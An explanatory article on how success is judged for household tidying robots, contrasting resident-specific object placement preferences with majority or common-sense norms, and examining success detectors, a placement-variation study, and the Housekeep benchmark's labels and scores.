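# User-specific object placement preferences as the standard for household tidying success

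## The tidying task and what counts as success

In household robotics, a placement preference is one person's wish about where an object in their home should go. It may include one place or several. A tidying robot succeeds only if things end up where the people who live there want them, and those places differ from home to home, so anyone who builds or tests one has to account for these preferences. For example, one person puts shirts in a dresser drawer, another puts them on a shelf, and a third hangs them in a closet (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, *TidyBot*, 2023). Here, "resident" means the person whose home the robot tidies and whose preferences count. Most papers call this person the "user".

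Household tidying is a product aim for the robot maker Figure, whose *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* puts "tidy the living room" near the top of the list of jobs people would give a home robot. Success is hard to grade because people may well disagree on whether a room is tidy, even though two strangers watching a video of a robot closing a drawer will nearly always agree on whether the drawer is shut. The strangers also don't live in the room, so their judgment may not reflect what the resident wants.

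### Rearrangement

Researchers treat tidying as a kind of rearrangement task. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposed rearrangement as a standard test for robots and simulated agents, defines it as bringing a physical environment into a specified state. That definition is very broad, but in the household versions the start and goal states differ only in the objects' positions, orientations and attributes, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022).

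A tidying problem consists of a scene, movable objects and receptacles. The scene is a room or a whole home with its furniture. A receptacle is any place an object can go, such as a shelf, drawer, counter or box. Some papers say "surface" instead, and *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) restricts "receptacle" to flat horizontal surfaces. The same type of receptacle in two different rooms counts as two receptacles, because a fruit basket that suits a kitchen counter may not suit a bathroom counter.

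An arrangement pairs each object in the scene with the receptacle it is on or in. Formally, it is a function *a* from the set of objects *O* to the set of receptacles *R*. Ten objects and twenty receptacles allow 20¹⁰ arrangements, about ten trillion. The robot begins with a start arrangement and leaves an end arrangement. The goal is the set *G* of arrangements that count as correct, and the robot succeeds if its end arrangement is in *G*.

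This description omits details that some people care about, such as how far back on the shelf a jar stands or which way its label faces. But even the choice of receptacle poses a problem, because somebody has to supply *G*.

### Three ways to supply the goal

The most direct way to define success is to give every object an explicit target. In AI Habitat's *Habitat Rearrangement Challenge 2022*, a competition for simulated robots, one sample problem starts with an apple in a closed fridge and gives a spot on the table as the apple's target. The robot has to work out that it must open the fridge first, but it is told where the apple belongs. In *Visual Room Rearrangement* (2021), the agent learns the targets by walking through the room in its goal configuration, and later has to restore that configuration after the room has been changed. With physical robots, people have pointed at the destinations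 or drawn up a target layout.

Explicit targets make success easy to check, since anyone with the list can compare it with the room. But someone has to write the list, and a resident who had to do so every evening might find it just as easy to put the things away. Wu and colleagues call it tedious and impractical to name a location for every object, and Kant and colleagues similarly object to having to write down a rule for where every object can or cannot go.

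The second way is to use an average norm, a rule about where objects belong that comes from many people's answers or a model's general knowledge, not from the resident. *Housekeep*, a benchmark of simulated tidying, takes its goals from the majority opinion of paid annotators. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can also supply an average norm because it picks up regularities in that text, such as milk being kept in the fridge. Average norms have the advantage of working on the first day in a home that nobody has described, and they will hardly ever be wrong about where milk goes.

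The third way is to take one resident's preferences as the goal. Let *P*(*o*) be the set of receptacles that this resident accepts for object *o*. The final arrangement is correct if *a*(*o*) lies in *P*(*o*) for every object. It is hard to learn *P* without asking the resident about every object. TidyBot, a robot system, asks for a handful of example placements and has a language model turn them into general rules. Other methods infer the missing preferences from the choices of people whose answers resemble the resident's.

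The boundaries here are not sharp. If a resident lists a place for every object, the explicit target and the resident's preferences are the same. The formula with *P*(*o*) evaluates each object separately, so it can't represent a resident's wish to keep the charger wherever the laptop is. It is still a good approximation for most of what people put away. It also makes clear that *P* belongs to a person, so the goal changes with the resident even if every object and shelf stays the same.

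### Why "tidy the room" does not pick out an end state

Suppose two residents, Ana and Ben, live in identical flats and take the same daily pills. Ana keeps hers on the kitchen counter so that she sees them, while Ben keeps his in the bathroom cabinet. Each tells the same robot to tidy up, and in both flats the pills end up in the bathroom cabinet. The robot has done its job in Ben's flat, but in Ana's it has removed the reminder she relies on, and she may miss a dose.

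The example is plausible. Kant and colleagues list medicines among the objects their annotators agreed on least, because people keep them in different places.

The two rooms look the same, so inspecting them can't distinguish these cases, which differ in where Ana wants her pills. The pills were on the counter when the robot arrived, but that is only weak evidence that she wants them there, because she may have forgotten to put them away.

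The instruction "put the pills in the bathroom cabinet" names an object and a receptacle, so it fixes what *G* requires of the pills. "Tidy the room" names neither, so although it excludes some arrangements, such as toys all over the floor, it allows a huge number of others. TidyBot's control loop has the robot pick up the nearest object on the floor, put it away and repeat until the floor is clear. A clear floor works as a stopping rule because the resident's examples have already settled where each thing goes. It would be far too weak as a definition of success, since a robot could satisfy it by tipping everything into the laundry basket.

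The instruction leaves so much open for two reasons, which call for different remedies. First, a single resident may accept several places for the same object. In an example from Kant and colleagues, a toy could go in the closet of the main bedroom or of the child's room. A judge can handle this by accepting either. Second, different residents accept different places, and accepting more places does not help here. If Ana wants her pills on the counter and Ben wants his in the cabinet, a judge that accepts both places will pass Ana's pills in the cabinet and Ben's on the counter, even though both residents would object.

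Developers can also define success themselves. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese press report on tests that Figure ran in 30 rented homes in 2026, gives the company's criterion for a tidied living room. The robot must put all of the 13 to 15 toys in a basket, and it gets no partial credit. This is a good test of whether a robot can find, grasp and carry things in an unfamiliar house. But the company chose the basket, and the criterion doesn't measure whether people in another home would want their toys there.

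### What a success detector takes in and gives out

A success detector is a program or model that determines from the end state whether the robot did the task. Many current ones also use a recording of the attempt. They are usually built on a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text and outputs text.

In the basic form of success detection, a model answers a question about a video. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, trained a model to watch a short clip and answer yes or no to "Did the robot successfully …?", with the task filled in. Newer detectors vary the format. The detector in Chen's *RoboJev* (2026) takes the instruction, ten frames of the attempt and any final frames from extra cameras, and returns probabilities of success and failure. *Video understanding*, Google's guide for developers using its Gemini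 Robotics ER 2 model, includes one prompt for finding the second at which the task was completed, with a null value if it never was, and another for estimating progress in steps of 20 percentage points.

In all of these, the detector gets pictures and a task description. If the description is "tidy the room", the detector has no information about what Ana wants. A developer could add a preference of hers to the description, such as "the pills belong on the kitchen counter", but would first have to know it.

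Without that information, the goal has to come from the model. *D&A* (2026), which uses vision-language models to score robot attempts, gives an example. One of its prompts has the model "define precisely what the environment would look like" once the robot has completely finished the task, and then rate each moment of the recording by its progress towards that state. For "close the drawer" this is harmless, and probably useful. For "tidy the room" the model has to make up an end arrangement, and without information about the resident it can only use general information about homes. It would then grade Ana's kitchen by an average norm, even though nobody had decided that it should.

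Du and colleagues recognized that a detector can fail because it misreads the scene or because success itself is ambiguous, as in their example of generating an entertaining story. Success at tidying a physical space is ambiguous too. They settled disagreements among their video labellers by majority vote, which is sensible when one labeller has overlooked something. But when labellers disagree about where pills belong, nobody has overlooked anything, and the vote produces an average norm.

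*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) distinguishes execution failures from planning failures. In an execution failure, the robot attempts an action but does not achieve the intended outcome, as when the gripper drops the bottle. In a planning failure, the intended action was already inappropriate before the robot moved. Putting Ana's pills neatly in the cabinet is a planning failure, even though the robot executes the action flawlessly. *FailBench* deliberately covers only execution failures, so a detector could score well on it without any information about whose pills these are.

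To count errors at all, one needs a ground truth, the placements that a benchmark treats as correct. If the resident's preferences are the ground truth, a detector can make two kinds of mistake. In a false success, the detector accepts a placement that the resident would reject. In a false failure, it rejects a placement that the resident wants. Suppose a detector works from the norm that medicine belongs in the bathroom cabinet:

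| Where the pills end up | Detector's verdict | In Ana's home | In Ben's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen counter | Failure | False failure | Correct |
| Bathroom cabinet | Success | False success | Correct |

The detector is right every time for Ben and wrong every time for Ana. Better eyesight would not change a single cell.

Detecting whether an object is in the right place is a different task from predicting where it should go. A predictor works before the robot acts, and researchers usually score it by placement accuracy, the share of objects put in the receptacle that the ground truth names. A detector works afterwards, from what it can observe. A good predictor of Ana's preferences could become part of a good detector, which would compare the predicted place with the actual one, but the detector would still have to recognise the pills and locate them. Most research on placement preferences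 measures prediction, so high placement accuracy is only indirect evidence about detectors.

### What hangs on the verdict

The verdict matters because other parts of the system act on it. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) count knowing when a task is done among the hardest challenges in robotics, and describe robots that use this judgement to move on to the next step or retry a failed one. Navasardyan and colleagues add that, outside the home, detectors supply rewards for training, filter training data and rank competing robot programs. They observe that developers typically treat the detectors' output in these roles as ground truth.

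The first issue is when the robot stops or retries. If the robot in Ana's flat has learned her habit and leaves the pills on the counter, the detector from the table reports failure, and the control program sends the robot back to try again. For the pills, the only change that will make the detector report success is moving them to the cabinet. Once the robot does that, it stops, with the pills in the wrong place for Ana even though it had left them in the right place at first.

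Training a robot on the detector's judgments spreads the error further. In reinforcement learning, a robot's control program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward. If the detector assigns the reward, the program earns it for pills in the cabinet but not for pills on the counter, in every home where it practises. If the detector filters recordings instead, it discards as failures those in which a robot rightly left the pills alone. Random mistakes, such as misreading a blurry frame, partly cancel over thousands of recordings. More data from the same detector will not correct mistakes that come from an average norm, because they all favour the cabinet.

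## How much people differ in where they put things

The more people differ in where they put things, the more often an average norm misjudges a home. If almost everyone kept pills in the bathroom cabinet, developers could reasonably treat Ana as a rare exception. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) measured these differences by giving 63 people the same objects and furniture and comparing where they put things.

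### Sixty-three people in the same two rooms

The participants worked online with pictures of a computer-generated kitchen and living room. They dragged each object into a receptacle to make an arrangement that felt natural to them. In each room, their first task was to place the objects from scratch, and their second was to change an existing layout into one they liked better. After each task, they rated their satisfaction with the result from 0 to 100. All were adults proficient in English, with a mean age of 32.

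They also rated their agreement with twelve statements about how they had decided. Fashae and colleagues wrote three statements for each of four considerations, which they call constructs:

- Spatial practicality means putting items where they fit best in the room.
- Habitual convenience means keeping frequently used items within easy reach.
- Semantic coherence means keeping items together if they serve the same task or are otherwise related.
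- Commonsense appropriateness means putting things where people would usually expect to find them.

Commonsense appropriateness is the construct closest to an average norm. Participants saw only statements, such as one about placing items according to their everyday routine, and not the names of the constructs. When Fashae and colleagues checked which answers varied together, they found four groups that largely matched the intended ones, though two of the twelve statements didn't fit clearly into a single group.

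### How often two people agree

To compare two arrangements, Fashae and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity. Treat each arrangement as a list of object–receptacle pairs, such as "kettle, countertop". The similarity is the number of pairs that appear in both lists, divided by the number of different pairs that appear in at least one. If two people place the same *N* objects and agree on *k* of them, the lists share *k* pairs and contain 2*N* − *k* different pairs between them, so

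*J* = *k* / (2*N* − *k*).

Two people who agree on five objects out of ten therefore get 5/15, or 0.33, which looks lower than most readers would expect for agreement on half the objects. Solving for the share of objects gives *k*/*N* = 2*J*/(1 + *J*), and with that the reported means become easier to read:

| Scene | Mean Jaccard similarity | Approximate share of objects two people put in the same place |
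|---|---|---|
| Both rooms | 0.27 | 43% |
| Kitchen | 0.33 | 50% |
| Living room | 0.22 | 36% |

The percentages are approximate because they were converted from a mean. Converting each pair of people separately and then averaging would give slightly lower figures. It made little difference whether participants started from scratch or from an existing layout.

The study's appendix gives the full placements of four participants. Two of them, P24 and P16, arranged the same kitchen as follows:

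| Object | P24 | P16 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | Fridge | Bowl on kitchen island |
| Bananas | Fridge | Bowl on kitchen island |
| Potatoes | Fridge | Lower cabinet |
| Crackers | Kitchen island | Countertop |
| Shopping bags | Metal rack | Lower cabinet |
| Tea towel | Lower cabinet | Oven handle |
| Cutlery | Drawers | Drawers |
| Kettle | Countertop | Countertop |
| Spice jar | Upper cupboards | Upper cupboards |
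| Surface cleaner | Lower cabinet | Lower cabinet |

They agree on four objects out of ten, for a similarity of 0.25. None of these placements would look like a mistake to a visitor, except perhaps the potatoes in the fridge. The objects they disagree on include fruit and crackers, which fits the low agreement Kant and colleagues found for fruit and packaged food. Fashae and colleagues suggest that people agree more about kitchens than living rooms because function limits the options more in a kitchen, while a book or a decoration can go in many places.

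People share norms to a considerable extent. The two lists above name nine receptacles, and two people who placed objects in nine receptacles at random would agree on only about 11% of them, far below 50%. But there is a limit to how well a shared norm can match people's placements. If fractions *p*₁, *p*₂, … of people choose each receptacle for an object, two random people agree with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, which is at least the square of the largest fraction. If that probability averages 43%, the most popular receptacle attracts at most about 66% of people on average, since 0.66² is roughly 0.43. So even a norm that assigned every object to its most popular receptacle among these same participants would have missed at least a third of their placements.

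A resident would not always mind such a miss, since one person may accept several places for an object. The 43% measures how often people make the same choice, and they would presumably accept each other's choices more often than that. Fashae and colleagues did not ask participants to judge each other's rooms.

### Satisfaction and conventional places

Fashae and colleagues then tested whether the four constructs predicted satisfaction. They sorted the satisfaction ratings into low, medium and high, and fitted a separate regression for each construct. The odds ratio in the table is the number by which the odds of a higher satisfaction level are multiplied when the construct's rating rises by one standard deviation, so a ratio of 1 means no link.

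| Construct | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic coherence | 3.10 | 1.49 to 6.45 | 0.002 |
| Spatial practicality | 3.01 | 1.67 to 5.44 | < 0.001 |
| Habitual convenience | 1.90 | 1.17 to 3.09 | 0.010 |
| Commonsense appropriateness | 1.62 | 0.91 to 2.90 | 0.102 |

Commonsense appropriateness was the only construct without a significant link. This doesn't show that residents don't care whether their things are where most people would expect. The interval runs from slightly below no effect to almost a tripling of the odds, and it overlaps heavily with the one for habitual convenience. The ratings also record how people said they had decided, not how conventional their rooms were.

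Fashae and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak result. The first is that common sense overlaps with the other constructs and so shares its effect with them. This doesn't fit their analysis very well, because each regression contained only one construct, so the other three could not have reduced its estimated effect. The second, more convincing explanation is that common sense works as a filter, ruling out unsafe or socially odd placements before the other considerations determine the choice among the rest. If nearly everyone keeps cleaning fluid away from food, doing so can't explain why some people are more satisfied than others.

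The participants' written comments fit this account. Participants appealed to common sense in only 7% of the 118 comments on satisfaction and 15% of the 47 comments on placement, usually together with some other reason. They gave spatial reasons in 57% and 60%, respectively. If the filter account is right, an average norm is useful for rejecting placements that almost nobody wants, such as milk on a bookshelf, but much less useful for choosing between the fridge and the fruit bowl.

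In the regressions, differences between participants also accounted for about two thirds of the variation in satisfaction that the constructs and tasks did not explain (intraclass correlations of 0.66 to 0.71). Fashae and colleagues take this as support for giving each person an individual set of weights. The support is weaker than it seems, because some people give high ratings whatever the room looks like, and that alone would produce high intraclass correlations. The placements themselves are better evidence that people want different things.

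### Predicting a room from four weights

If people differ mainly in how much each construct matters to them, a robot might need only four numbers per resident. Fashae and colleagues tried this with a planner, a program that searches for the highest-scoring arrangement. They turned each participant's questionnaire answers into four weights that add up to 1. P24, for example, had a weight of 0.40 for habitual convenience and 0.08 for common sense. The planner scored possible arrangements on each construct, multiplied the scores by the weights and added up the results.

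The scores needed further information, such as how often people use an object and which objects belong together. Fashae and colleagues estimated this from placements in the first task and had the language model GPT-4 rate how sensible each placement was. They then compared the planner's arrangement with the one the participant made in the second task.

Placement accuracy for four participants with different weights for the four constructs was 0.90 and 0.80 in the two kitchens, and 0.60 and 0.40 in the two living rooms. Accuracy was lowest for P32, who weighted all four constructs equally and so gave the planner little guidance. Some errors were strange. The planner put P24's crackers in the fridge, and in both living rooms it put the throw pillow in a decorative bowl.

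The study is a demonstration more than a test, because Fashae and colleagues picked the four participants as representative profiles, used only ten objects per room, and did not include a comparison with a planner that used the average participant's weights. The accuracy might depend a lot on the first-task placements and little on the weights. Still, the two kitchens show how much less successful an arrangement can look when it is judged by the wrong person's preferences. The arrangement that matched P16 on nine objects matches P24 on only four, and the one that matched P24 on eight matches P16 on four.

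### What people do in their own homes

The participants were dragging icons around a picture, so they had no routines in that kitchen and would never have to find anything in it. They also had to put every object somewhere in the room. One participant put several things on the coffee table because they didn't belong in a living room at all. Such forced choices probably exaggerate the differences between people. But everyone had identical furniture and no partner or children to accommodate, which removes some of the reasons real homes differ. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 43% is not a reliable estimate for real households.

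Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, ran a home study of kitchen organization and published a dataset of real kitchens. They used it to try out object return, which is working out where an item goes back. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) reports that Cha and colleagues trained classifiers to predict where objects are in people's homes from features of both the users and the objects. Pantofaru, Takayama and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the role of robots in home organization*, interviewed people about organization in their homes, including family dynamics and failures.

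People differ in where they keep medicines. In *The role of home medication storage location in increasing medication adherence*, Gualtieri, Shaveet and colleagues (2022) surveyed 580 US adults aged 40 and over about where they keep prescriptions they take regularly. The most common locations were the nightstand drawer (27%), kitchen cabinets (25%) and the top of the nightstand (23%). Only 19% used the bathroom medicine cabinet. No location came close to a majority, even though respondents could choose more than one and named about two on average. *There Is Method to This Madness*, a study of older adults, also found medicines spread across the kitchen, bathroom and bedroom, often next to glassware or personal items.

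So a detector with the norm "medicine belongs in the medicine cabinet" would conflict with where most of these households keep their medicine. Location may also matter for health. In the survey by Gualtieri and colleagues, people who used a nightstand drawer had lower odds of having forgotten a dose in the past two weeks (odds ratio 0.56), and people who used a kitchen cabinet had higher odds (1.71). These are unadjusted associations from a self-reported survey of volunteers, so they don't show that moving the bottle would change how often people forget. In the same survey, 94% said they would be open to guidance on where to store a new prescription, which suggests that many people are not firmly attached to their current storage place.

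Others choose carefully where to keep things, for reasons a camera would not pick up even if it saw the location. Chery, Gualtieri and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring medication adherence in racial/ethnic minorities*, interviewed 20 US adults, seven of whom chose a storage place because they would see the medicine there. One participant knew that many people use the medicine cabinet but expected to "probably totally forget" anything kept inside it. Ana leaves her pills on the counter for the same reason. Another participant kept medicine in a dresser to hide it from roommates, and a third kept it on top of a dresser beside the skin products used at bedtime.

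The best evidence on the other side comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*. They asked 200 adults which rooms they keep 15 everyday objects in and how fixed each object's place is. Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets had the most fixed places, while phones, water bottles and notebooks were among the least fixed. They then compared two ways for a robot to guess where an object is. One used the population's most frequent locations, and the other also used the resident's scores on a personality test. In blind comparisons, leaving out ties, participants preferred the personality-based guess to the one based only on the population just 28% of the time for the most fixed objects and 36% for the least fixed.

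That supports using average norms, particularly for toothbrushes. But personality is a very indirect guide to where someone keeps a notebook, and it doesn't follow that the average would beat an answer from the resident. The guesses were also about rooms, and people can agree on the room but disagree about the receptacle. Li and colleagues found that blankets were among the most fixed objects, yet in the online living room P23 put the blanket on the sofa and P32 put it in a cupboard.

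### Reach, sight and culture

Some residents can't use the conventional place at all. For *Kitchen Living in Later Life*, Maguire, Peace and colleagues (2014) interviewed 48 people in their 60s to 90s at home in England and measured the heights of their worktops and shelves. Problems with reaching, bending, dexterity and sight became more common with age. Loughborough University's *More ‘awareness’ over kitchen design for older people vital, say Loughborough researchers* lists high wall cupboards among the difficulties and reports that some residents coped by climbing on stools or steps. A wheelchair user quoted in *Developing Content for the Food Environment Assessment Survey Tool (FEAST)* could not use any high storage and kept running out of room.

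These studies document what people can't reach but not where they put those things instead. Many presumably end up on the worktop or in a low drawer. One of Fashae's participants preferred a drawer for spice jars because of height. A detector that expects clear worktops and full wall cupboards would wrongly report a failure in a kitchen arranged this way. If a robot then moved everything to the wall cupboards, the resident might have to climb on a stool to get a plate, or go without.

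For blind residents, a consistent place can matter more than a conventional one. A participant in *Assistive technology use in domestic activities by people who are blind* stressed the need to label and store cleaning supplies carefully, because it is easy to forget where rarely used items are. If a robot moved a cleaning product to a more usual shelf, this person might not be able to find it.

There is much less evidence on culture. Maguire and colleagues saw no cultural or religious differences in how people used their kitchens, but 46 of their 48 participants were White British. Li and colleagues list culture, household composition and accessibility needs among the influences their model leaves out. Fashae and colleagues argue that basic norms of safety and hygiene vary less across cultures than taste does. This is plausible, and if true it would help a robot that used common sense only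 as a filter, but they did not compare participants from different cultures.

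## Majority opinion as the standard: Housekeep

Housekeep scores a robot on how well it tidies a whole home without being told where anything goes. Kant and colleagues released it in 2022 as a test of common sense, and they decided what counts as tidy by vote. The simulated robot has a wheeled base and one arm. It starts at a random point in an unfamiliar furnished home and has to explore, work out which objects are out of place, and carry each one to a better receptacle. Nobody lives in these homes, so no resident's preferences could serve as the ground truth.

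### From answers to labels

Kant and colleagues recruited 372 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each screen showed an object, the name of a room and the receptacles in that room. For a salt shaker in a kitchen, for example, the annotator dragged every kitchen receptacle into one of three columns:

- correct, for places where the object would be after someone has tidied the house
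- misplaced, for places where it might be lying around before that
- implausible, for places where nobody would expect it in any house, tidy or not.

Annotators then ranked the receptacles in the first two columns from best to worst. They could put several receptacles in the correct column, or none if the object didn't belong in the room, such as a fork in a bathroom. This is an advantage over the study by Fashae and colleagues, whose participants had to choose one place for each object.

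Ten people judged each of the 4,556 combinations of 268 object categories and 17 room types, which took 1,633 hours. The average annotator judged about 120 combinations, less than 3% of the total, so no one came close to describing a whole home.

The instructions asked annotators where the object was "likely to be placed/stored in this room in a clean house", which may not be where they keep it themselves. Someone who keeps bread in the fridge, but knows that most people don't, could honestly have answered either way. The instructions also said that annotators' preferences might vary and that the study was meant to capture this diversity. So some annotators probably reported their own habits, and others what they thought was usual.

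Let *c*(*o*, *r*) be the share of annotators who called receptacle *r* correct for object *o*. Housekeep labels the receptacle correct if *c*(*o*, *r*) > 0.5, which with ten annotators means at least six votes. It uses this majority label in place of *P*(*o*), the set of receptacles that a particular resident accepts. A receptacle counts as misplaced if more than half of the annotators called it misplaced. Some receptacles get neither majority, and leaving an object there counts as a failure.

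Ten people are a small sample for a cut-off this sharp, so some of the labels don't even reflect what most people think. Suppose 60% of the population would call a certain shelf correct for a certain object. If the ten annotators are a random draw from that population, there is a 37% chance that fewer than six of them will call it correct, and the shelf will then count as wrong. A shelf that only 40% of people would accept has a 17% chance of passing.

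### Bananas and scissors

Kant and colleagues list the labels for a few objects in their appendix. For a banana in the kitchen, only the shelf and the counter count as correct, out of sixteen receptacles. The fridge and the kitchen table count as wrong. In the study by Fashae and colleagues, participant P24 put the bananas in the fridge, so a robot that did the same for P24 would fail under Housekeep.

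The vote can also be very lenient. Scissors have at least one correct receptacle in 15 of the 17 room types, including the bathroom, the pantry and the lobby. A banana has one in the home office and the child's room, though not in the dining room. This is because annotators saw one room at a time and had to say where in that room the object would go. Six people can easily agree that scissors in a bathroom belong in a particular cabinet, even if none of them would carry the kitchen scissors there. A robot that did so would still get full marks, even though the resident would have to search the house for the scissors.

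So the labels can be too strict within a room, which produces false failures for residents with less common habits. They can also be too lenient across rooms, which produces false successes that could affect even residents with ordinary habits.

The labels also don't distinguish between putting an object in a receptacle and putting it on top. Under the annotation instructions, either was acceptable, so a vote for a cabinet covers both the inside and the top. The difference matters a lot to someone who can't reach the top.

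### Four scores

Kant and colleagues compute four scores for how well the robot rearranged the home. In the formulas, *a*(*o*) is the receptacle that holds object *o* at the end of the episode (one run in one home), and *O* is the set of all objects in the episode. *M* is the set of objects that were out of place at the start or that the robot picked up, and *n* is the number of objects in *M*. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

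| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Episode Success | ∏ over *o* in *O* of 1[*c*(*o*, *a*(*o*)) > 0.5] | 1 if every object in the home is in a majority-approved place, otherwise 0 |
| Object Success | (1/*n*) ∑ over *o* in *M* of 1[*c*(*o*, *a*(*o*)) > 0.5] | Share of the objects in *M* that are in a majority-approved place |
| Soft Object Success | (1/*n*) ∑ over *o* in *M* of *c*(*o*, *a*(*o*)) | Average share of annotators who approve of an object's final place |
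| Rearrange Quality | (1/*n*) ∑ over *o* in *M* of 1[*c*(*o*, *a*(*o*)) > 0.5] · *q*(*o*, *a*(*o*)) | Like Object Success, but with more credit for places that annotators ranked higher |

Here *q* is a mean reciprocal rank. A first choice is worth 1, a second choice 1/2, a third choice 1/3 and so on, and *q* is the average of these values. (The formula for Rearrange Quality in the paper's appendix lacks the division by *n*, but the description next to it calls the score an average.)

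Object Success is placement accuracy with the majority's labels as ground truth. Because *M* includes everything the robot picked up, the robot's score falls if it moves an object from a correct place to a wrong one.

Suppose ten annotators judge where a jar of jam belongs in a kitchen. Seven say the cabinet is correct, six say the counter and three say the fridge. The votes add up to more than ten because an annotator can approve of several places.

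| Where the robot leaves the jam | Votes | Object Success | Soft Object Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 7 of 10 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Counter | 6 of 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fridge | 3 of 10 | 0 | 0.3 |

Putting the jar in the cabinet or on the counter counts as a full success, and putting it in the fridge counts as a failure, though three people in ten chose the fridge. A jar in the fridge also scores 0 for Rearrange Quality, even if all three ranked the fridge first. Episode Success is 0 too, however well the robot places everything else. Only Soft Object Success gives any credit for the three votes.

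Even that score does not show who cast each vote. The three people who chose the fridge might also accept the cabinet, so a robot that always used the cabinet would suit all three. Or they might accept only the fridge, while the other seven all accept the cabinet and six of those seven also accept the counter. The cabinet would then be wrong for three people in ten. Both groups produce the same votes and therefore the same scores, so telling them apart requires knowing which votes came from the same person.

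The scoring program reads each object's position directly from the simulator, so it works like a success detector that never misjudges where an object is. If a resident disagreed with its score, the cause would be the labels. Housekeep uses the program to test robots, and the results don't measure how well a detector would judge success from camera images.

### What the robots scored in 2022

Kant and colleagues built a robot program with two main parts. One explores the home, and the other, the ranker, decides which objects are out of place and where they should go. To find out which part caused the failures, they replaced each in turn with an oracle. The oracle ranker has the annotators' answers, and the oracle explorer has the location of everything in the home. The first four rows below are for object categories included in the ranker's training, and the last is for new categories.

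| Ranker | Exploration | Episode Success | Object Success | Soft Object Success | Rearrange Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Oracle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Oracle | Robot's own | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Language model | Oracle | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Language model | Robot's own | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Language model, new categories | Robot's own | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

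The scores in the first row are perfect by construction, because the oracle acts on the same labels used to score it. The 0.65 beside them means that, on average, 35% of annotators did not call the oracle's placement correct. A robot can therefore get full marks on Object Success and still put many things where a particular resident doesn't want them. Kant and colleagues also attribute the 0.65 to imperfect agreement among their annotators.

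In the third row, Object Success falls from 1.00 to 0.44, while Soft Object Success falls only from 0.65 to 0.46. We can use these scores to estimate roughly how much support the "failed" placements had. If the successful 44% of objects had the same average support as the oracle's placements, they contribute 0.44 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29 to the soft score. The other 56% contribute the remaining 0.17, or about 0.31 each. So roughly three in ten annotators approved of the average placement that Housekeep counted as a failure, about as many as chose the fridge in the jam example. The estimate depends on the assumption about the successful placements, and the failures include objects that the robot never moved, but many of the failed placements were probably in places that a sizeable minority of people would be happy with.

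The ranker used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kant and colleagues added a small network on top and trained it on the annotators' answers for 40% of the objects. Without this training, RoBERTa ranked receptacles slightly worse than chance and put chairs and carpets among the highest. After training, the ranker did much better than chance, even on new categories. But GloVe, an older set of word vectors, gave almost the same Object Success in the full robot (0.29 and 0.23) when trained in the same way. The ranker thus learned this average norm largely from the annotators' answers. An early version of the paper says that the robot generalizes to unseen objects in unknown environments, while the published version says only that it "generalizes to some extent".

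The robot received perfect labels for everything in its camera's view, so poor vision doesn't explain the low scores. In about a quarter of the episodes in one of the larger test homes, it saw all the misplaced objects but moved nothing, because the ranker failed to recognise them as misplaced. In other episodes, it moved objects that were already in a correct place.

Choosing the receptacle was much harder for the language model than choosing the room. In a further test with new categories, Kant and colleagues let the model choose only the room and gave it the right receptacles within each room. Object Success was 0.63, almost the same as the 0.65 with a perfect ranker. When the model chose only the receptacle, Object Success dropped to 0.32. Part of the reason is that the labels count so many rooms as correct, such as 15 out of 17 for scissors, that it is hard to pick a wrong one.

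### How errors add up over a room

Episode Success is far lower than Object Success because a single wrong object makes the whole episode fail. If a robot gets each object right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *k* objects right with probability *p*ᵏ. Kant and colleagues apply this to the robot with the language-model ranker and perfect exploration. It has to move about four objects per episode, and with a success rate of 46% they calculate 0.46⁴ ≈ 0.045. Their results table lists Object Success as 0.44, which would give 0.44⁴ ≈ 0.037. Both results are close to the observed Episode Success of 0.04.

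At that rate, even a fairly good robot rarely finishes a room. To place all four objects correctly in half of its episodes, it would need to get 84% of placements right, and with ten objects it would need 93%.

The formula works less well when errors are not independent. The robot with the oracle ranker and its own exploration placed 64% of objects correctly, for which the formula predicts an Episode Success of 0.17. The actual figure was 0.35. This robot fails when it doesn't find an object or a suitable place for it, and such failures probably cluster. It may find everything in a small house, but if it never reaches the far end of a large one, it misses everything there.

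### How disagreement drops out

Kant and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often pairs of people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the observed share of agreeing pairs and *E* is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. By the usual convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". About 90% of the Housekeep data fell into these two bands. From this, Kant and colleagues conclude that they have a high-quality ground truth on which the majority of annotators agree.

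But Housekeep calculated kappa after keeping only the eight of each ten annotations that agreed best with one another. This can raise the measured agreement a lot. Suppose seven people call a receptacle correct and three don't. Of the 45 possible pairs, 24 agree, or 53%. Without two of the three dissenters, 21 of 28 pairs agree, or 75%, even though still only seven people call the receptacle correct.

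It is reasonable to filter like this because some people paid to do online tasks click through them carelessly, but the filter also removes unusual preferences. If two annotators out of ten really do keep their medicine in a bedroom drawer, the filter is most likely to remove their answers. The labels are unaffected because they still use all ten votes, but the reported "fair to moderate" agreement leaves out the fifth of the answers that disagreed most with the rest.

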